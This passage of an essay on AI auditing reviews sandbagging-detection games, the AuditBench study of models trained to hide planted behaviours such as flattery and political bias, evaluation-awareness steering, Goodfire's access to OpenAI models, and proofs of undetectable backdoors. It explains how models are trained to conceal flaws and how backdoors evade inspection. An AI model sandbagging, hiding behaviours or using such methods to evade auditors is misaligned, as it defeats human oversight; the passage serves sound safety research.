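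Inspecting model internals worked better than reading answers, but not well enough for verification. The deception probes correctly indicated sandbagging in one model on many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues say that relying on them would have improved predictions somewhat. But the probes also responded to harmless habits such as double negatives. The blue team couldn't tell the true positives from the false positives, so it gave the probes little weight.

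Training the models was the most useful method. A single correct demonstration of a test question was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models on that test. Training sometimes improved the benign models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time before it could try this on Yew or on Oak's hacking exercises.

An auditor may not need to know whether a model is sandbagging. To find out what the coding assistant could do for a criminal, the auditor can train it on a few demonstrations of the task and then measure its performance. This requires someone who can demonstrate the task, which is a problem for abilities that no human has. Taylor and colleagues also caution that abilities may be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals than from one trained to underperform unless given a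 password.

The rules favoured the inspectors by barring the red team from training its models to evade detectors that read activations. Earlier research had shown that such training can work, and a dishonest developer would be free to use it.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could run thousands of games. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies flattered users, some favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic.

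Each behaviour came in four versions. The researchers planted it either with chats that demonstrated it or with invented documents that described it. They then trained the model to hide it, either with evasive answers alone or, more harshly, by also penalising answers that revealed the behaviour.

The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

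| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated testing program, Petri | No | 30.9% |
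| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper was another AI model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or change activations helped most on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then given the milder concealment training. On these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the harsher concealment training, the same tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than ordinary chat alone. Even where the activation tools helped, the best text-based tools did better.

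The results depend heavily on which behaviour the agent is looking for. One set of models was sceptical about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version, the agent found this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and led the agent to ask about AI policy. An activation oracle raised the count to 14, though two of the text-based tools reached 15. None of the internal tools helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write the user's next message revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

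Good evidence did not always help the agent. When the planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems, the autoencoder showed features about the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Models steered towards honesty often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. A better investigator than Haiku 4.5 might use the same tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of support to matter less as agents improve. Goodfire had made the autoencoders for the original Llama model, so they may not have fitted the altered copies perfectly.

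These results seriously weaken the idea that inspecting a model's internals is simply a stronger form of auditing. However, auditors would still need more access than an ordinary customer has, because having a model continue raw text or write the user's message requires control over the exact input, which public chat products don't usually offer.

A real audit would also be harder than the game in some respects. Every model in AuditBench had something to find, and the agent could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether there is a problem. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than flaws that develop by accident, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave readable traces. However, Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, agent and tests, so anyone with enough computing power can check these findings.

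### Published findings and who can repeat them

Developers have begun to use internals to study how models behave when they recognise a test. Neel Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic had studied evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model and found that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

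Steering in such a test means finding the pattern of activations that goes with recognising a test, weakening it and running the test again. If the model then misbehaves more, its earlier good behaviour was probably partly a response to being tested. This could help with the Volkswagen problem when the model, rather than the developer, recognises the test. But Anthropic's public service returns text and not activations, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude without Anthropic's permission, and until they get it the finding is another self-report by the company.

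Goodfire's work on an open model is easier to check. In October 2026, its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that neural networks are much easier to understand than most of the field believed. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each side counts as a "neuron pole". In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two.

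Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3-32B, so critics can examine the same neurons. They will also need Goodfire's criteria, because people can disagree about whether a neuron that responds to several related things has one job. Cammarata called the audit preliminary. Mowshowitz considers the work solid but overstated in places, and says the apparent jump from an earlier figure of 1.7% is not a like-for-like comparison. Knowing each neuron's main job would also not show what the neurons do in combination.

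### Goodfire inside OpenAI

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI comes close to the strongest one in the table, since outside specialists will examine the model's internals with their own tools. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, the specialists will have access to internal signals while OpenAI's models are training. In this work, which Goodfire calls "model forensics", its staff will look for known risks and unexpected behaviour that ordinary monitoring may have missed.

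The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the public will see only what Goodfire publishes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) said Goodfire had the vaguest terms of the four assessors, because nobody has explained what "deep access" covers. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's criticism of the wording is fair. If Goodfire reports no problems, readers can't tell what that means without knowing which training runs it can see.

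Goodfire's independence is hard to judge, even though it refused a takeover by OpenAI. IT之家, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI offered over four times the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire announced in February. Goodfire's managers declined because they thought staying independent and selling to several AI developers could be worth more in the long run. That protects Goodfire from control by one developer, but it makes developers its customers. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, also owns a small stake in Goodfire after investing $1 million in 2025.

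Using the same detectors to fix a model and to vouch for it is also a problem, because training against a probe, like training against a test, can teach a model to hide a flaw. An evaluator therefore needs detectors that OpenAI has never trained against. Goodfire or one of the other assessors could keep some in reserve, but none of the published terms mentions this.

### Flaws that no inspection can find

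Better tools would not expose every flaw. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide some flaws even from an inspector who has the model's weights. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a program that decides on loans. The program is accurate, but anyone who knows a secret key can get an application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

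Their first method works on any model and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes the output if it does. Finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Black-box testing will therefore not expose the backdoor. The proof does not rule out finding the backdoor by reading the weights.

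A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a model trained with random Fourier features, a technique in which a program computes many random wave-like functions of its input and learns only how much weight to give each one. The trainer follows the procedure exactly, on the right data, but chooses the "random" numbers that define the functions so that they share a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in this direction reverses the sign of every function, and so reverses the model's decision. The numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know the direction, so an inspector who has them, along with the weights and the training data, still has no efficient way to tell that anything is wrong.

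The proof assumes that the inspector has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems that some modern encryption also depends on are as hard as cryptographers believe. It covers only random Fourier features and, under a different assumption, a simple network with one hidden layer. Nobody has proved the same for the way companies train large language models. It would be unwise to assume that these models can't be tampered with in a similar way, but the proof doesn't show that they can.

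Goldwasser and colleagues considered several remedies. A little more training may not remove their signature-based backdoors. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but only if the inspector knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are. The most promising remedy for the second method is for the verifier to supply the random numbers before training starts. Having the developer commit to its own numbers in advance would not be enough, because it could commit to rigged ones.

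Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) showed that a more common kind of attack, in which the attacker plants a trigger only through the labels on poisoned training examples, cannot achieve this secrecy. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can rerun the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, both the attacker and the defender succeeded. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance.

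Kaneko's result is reassuring if the worry is that an outsider has slipped bad data into a developer's training set. It does much less to reassure someone who suspects the developer, because a developer can also write a backdoor directly into the weights or rig the random numbers, and the result covers neither. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, which access to the weights does not provide.

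### The difficulty of proving that nothing is there

Many people in AI safety have hoped that inspection would eventually provide near-certainty. They argue that a deceptive model could tell its overseers whatever they wanted to hear, but that faking its internal computations would be much harder. Amodei wrote that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and identify the models' dangerous knowledge.

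Nanda used to believe that interpretability could make safeguards highly reliable, but he argued against this in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws but argues that interpretability has equally serious ones, even if models make no effort to hide their thoughts. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the best tools for separating them make errors. An inspector who finds no sign of deception may also have missed it. Nanda thinks that neither approach will give high reliability, which he loosely defines as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, against AI systems far smarter than people.

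Current explanations are far from complete. One commenter on the essay wrote that no explanation so far accounted for more than 20% to 50% of the tiny part of a model it addressed. Chris Olah of Anthropic, a pioneer of the field, has said that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Cammarata's results may yet justify more optimism. But even if inspectors understood 97% of the two million poles in a network with a million neurons, 60,000 would remain, and nobody knows how few a hidden behaviour would need.

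Nanda is not very confident in his forecast, partly because large numbers of AI systems doing research might make discoveries that people would not. This is a reasonable caveat, but a developer releasing a model now cannot support a claim about it with research that nobody has done yet.

### One layer among several

Nanda still wants companies to use interpretability as one of several methods, because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. His team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods it can test on current ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a convert to probes, which he called boring but effective.

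The auditing games may understate how useful internal methods are on commercial models. Another commenter on Nanda's essay pointed out that companies train their products far more heavily than researchers train experimental models to sound friendly and harmless. A commercial model's text may therefore reveal less about it, which would make its activations relatively more informative. This is plausible, but the advantage would shrink if companies also began to train against probes.

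A probe is most useful for suggesting where to look. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden flaw, and a probe flags 90% of the flawed models but also 10% of the sound ones. Only about 8% of the flagged models would be flawed, so a flag alone would be a poor reason to block a release. Suppose an inspector then asks each flagged model targeted questions, which reproduce the flaw in half of the flawed models and almost never give a false confirmation. A confirmed flag is then nearly certain to be right, and the two methods together find 45% of the flaws.

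In successful AuditBench runs, the autoencoder often pointed to a topic, such as AI regulation, and the agent then got the model to show its bias in conversation. Conversations are easier to share as evidence, because anyone with black-box access can repeat them, while only people with the weights can repeat a probe's score. One commenter on Nanda's essay doubted that evidence from internals alone would ever convince other people that a model was deceptive. A company would have the same trouble using a chart of activations to persuade a sceptical regulator that its product is safe.

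### What inspection can test in a developer's documents

Inspection can test some statements in a system card, but it cannot replace the card. Statements about a model's abilities are the easiest to test, because training the model on a few demonstrations can reveal hidden abilities.

As with bounties, a search that finds no hidden aims is weak evidence that a model has none. The result is worth reporting only with some measure of how well the search can detect flaws, such as how often the same team and tools found flaws planted in similar models. Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that the planted flaws should come from several kinds of training, since an auditor who practised only on the easiest models would greatly overestimate the search's power.

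The weights contain no usable record of the developer's conduct, and an inspector relies on the developer's account of the training to know where to look. Which tools are likely to work depends on whether the developer trained on chats or documents, whether it penalised the model for revealing things, and which probes it trained against. Most of that information exists only in the developer's own records.
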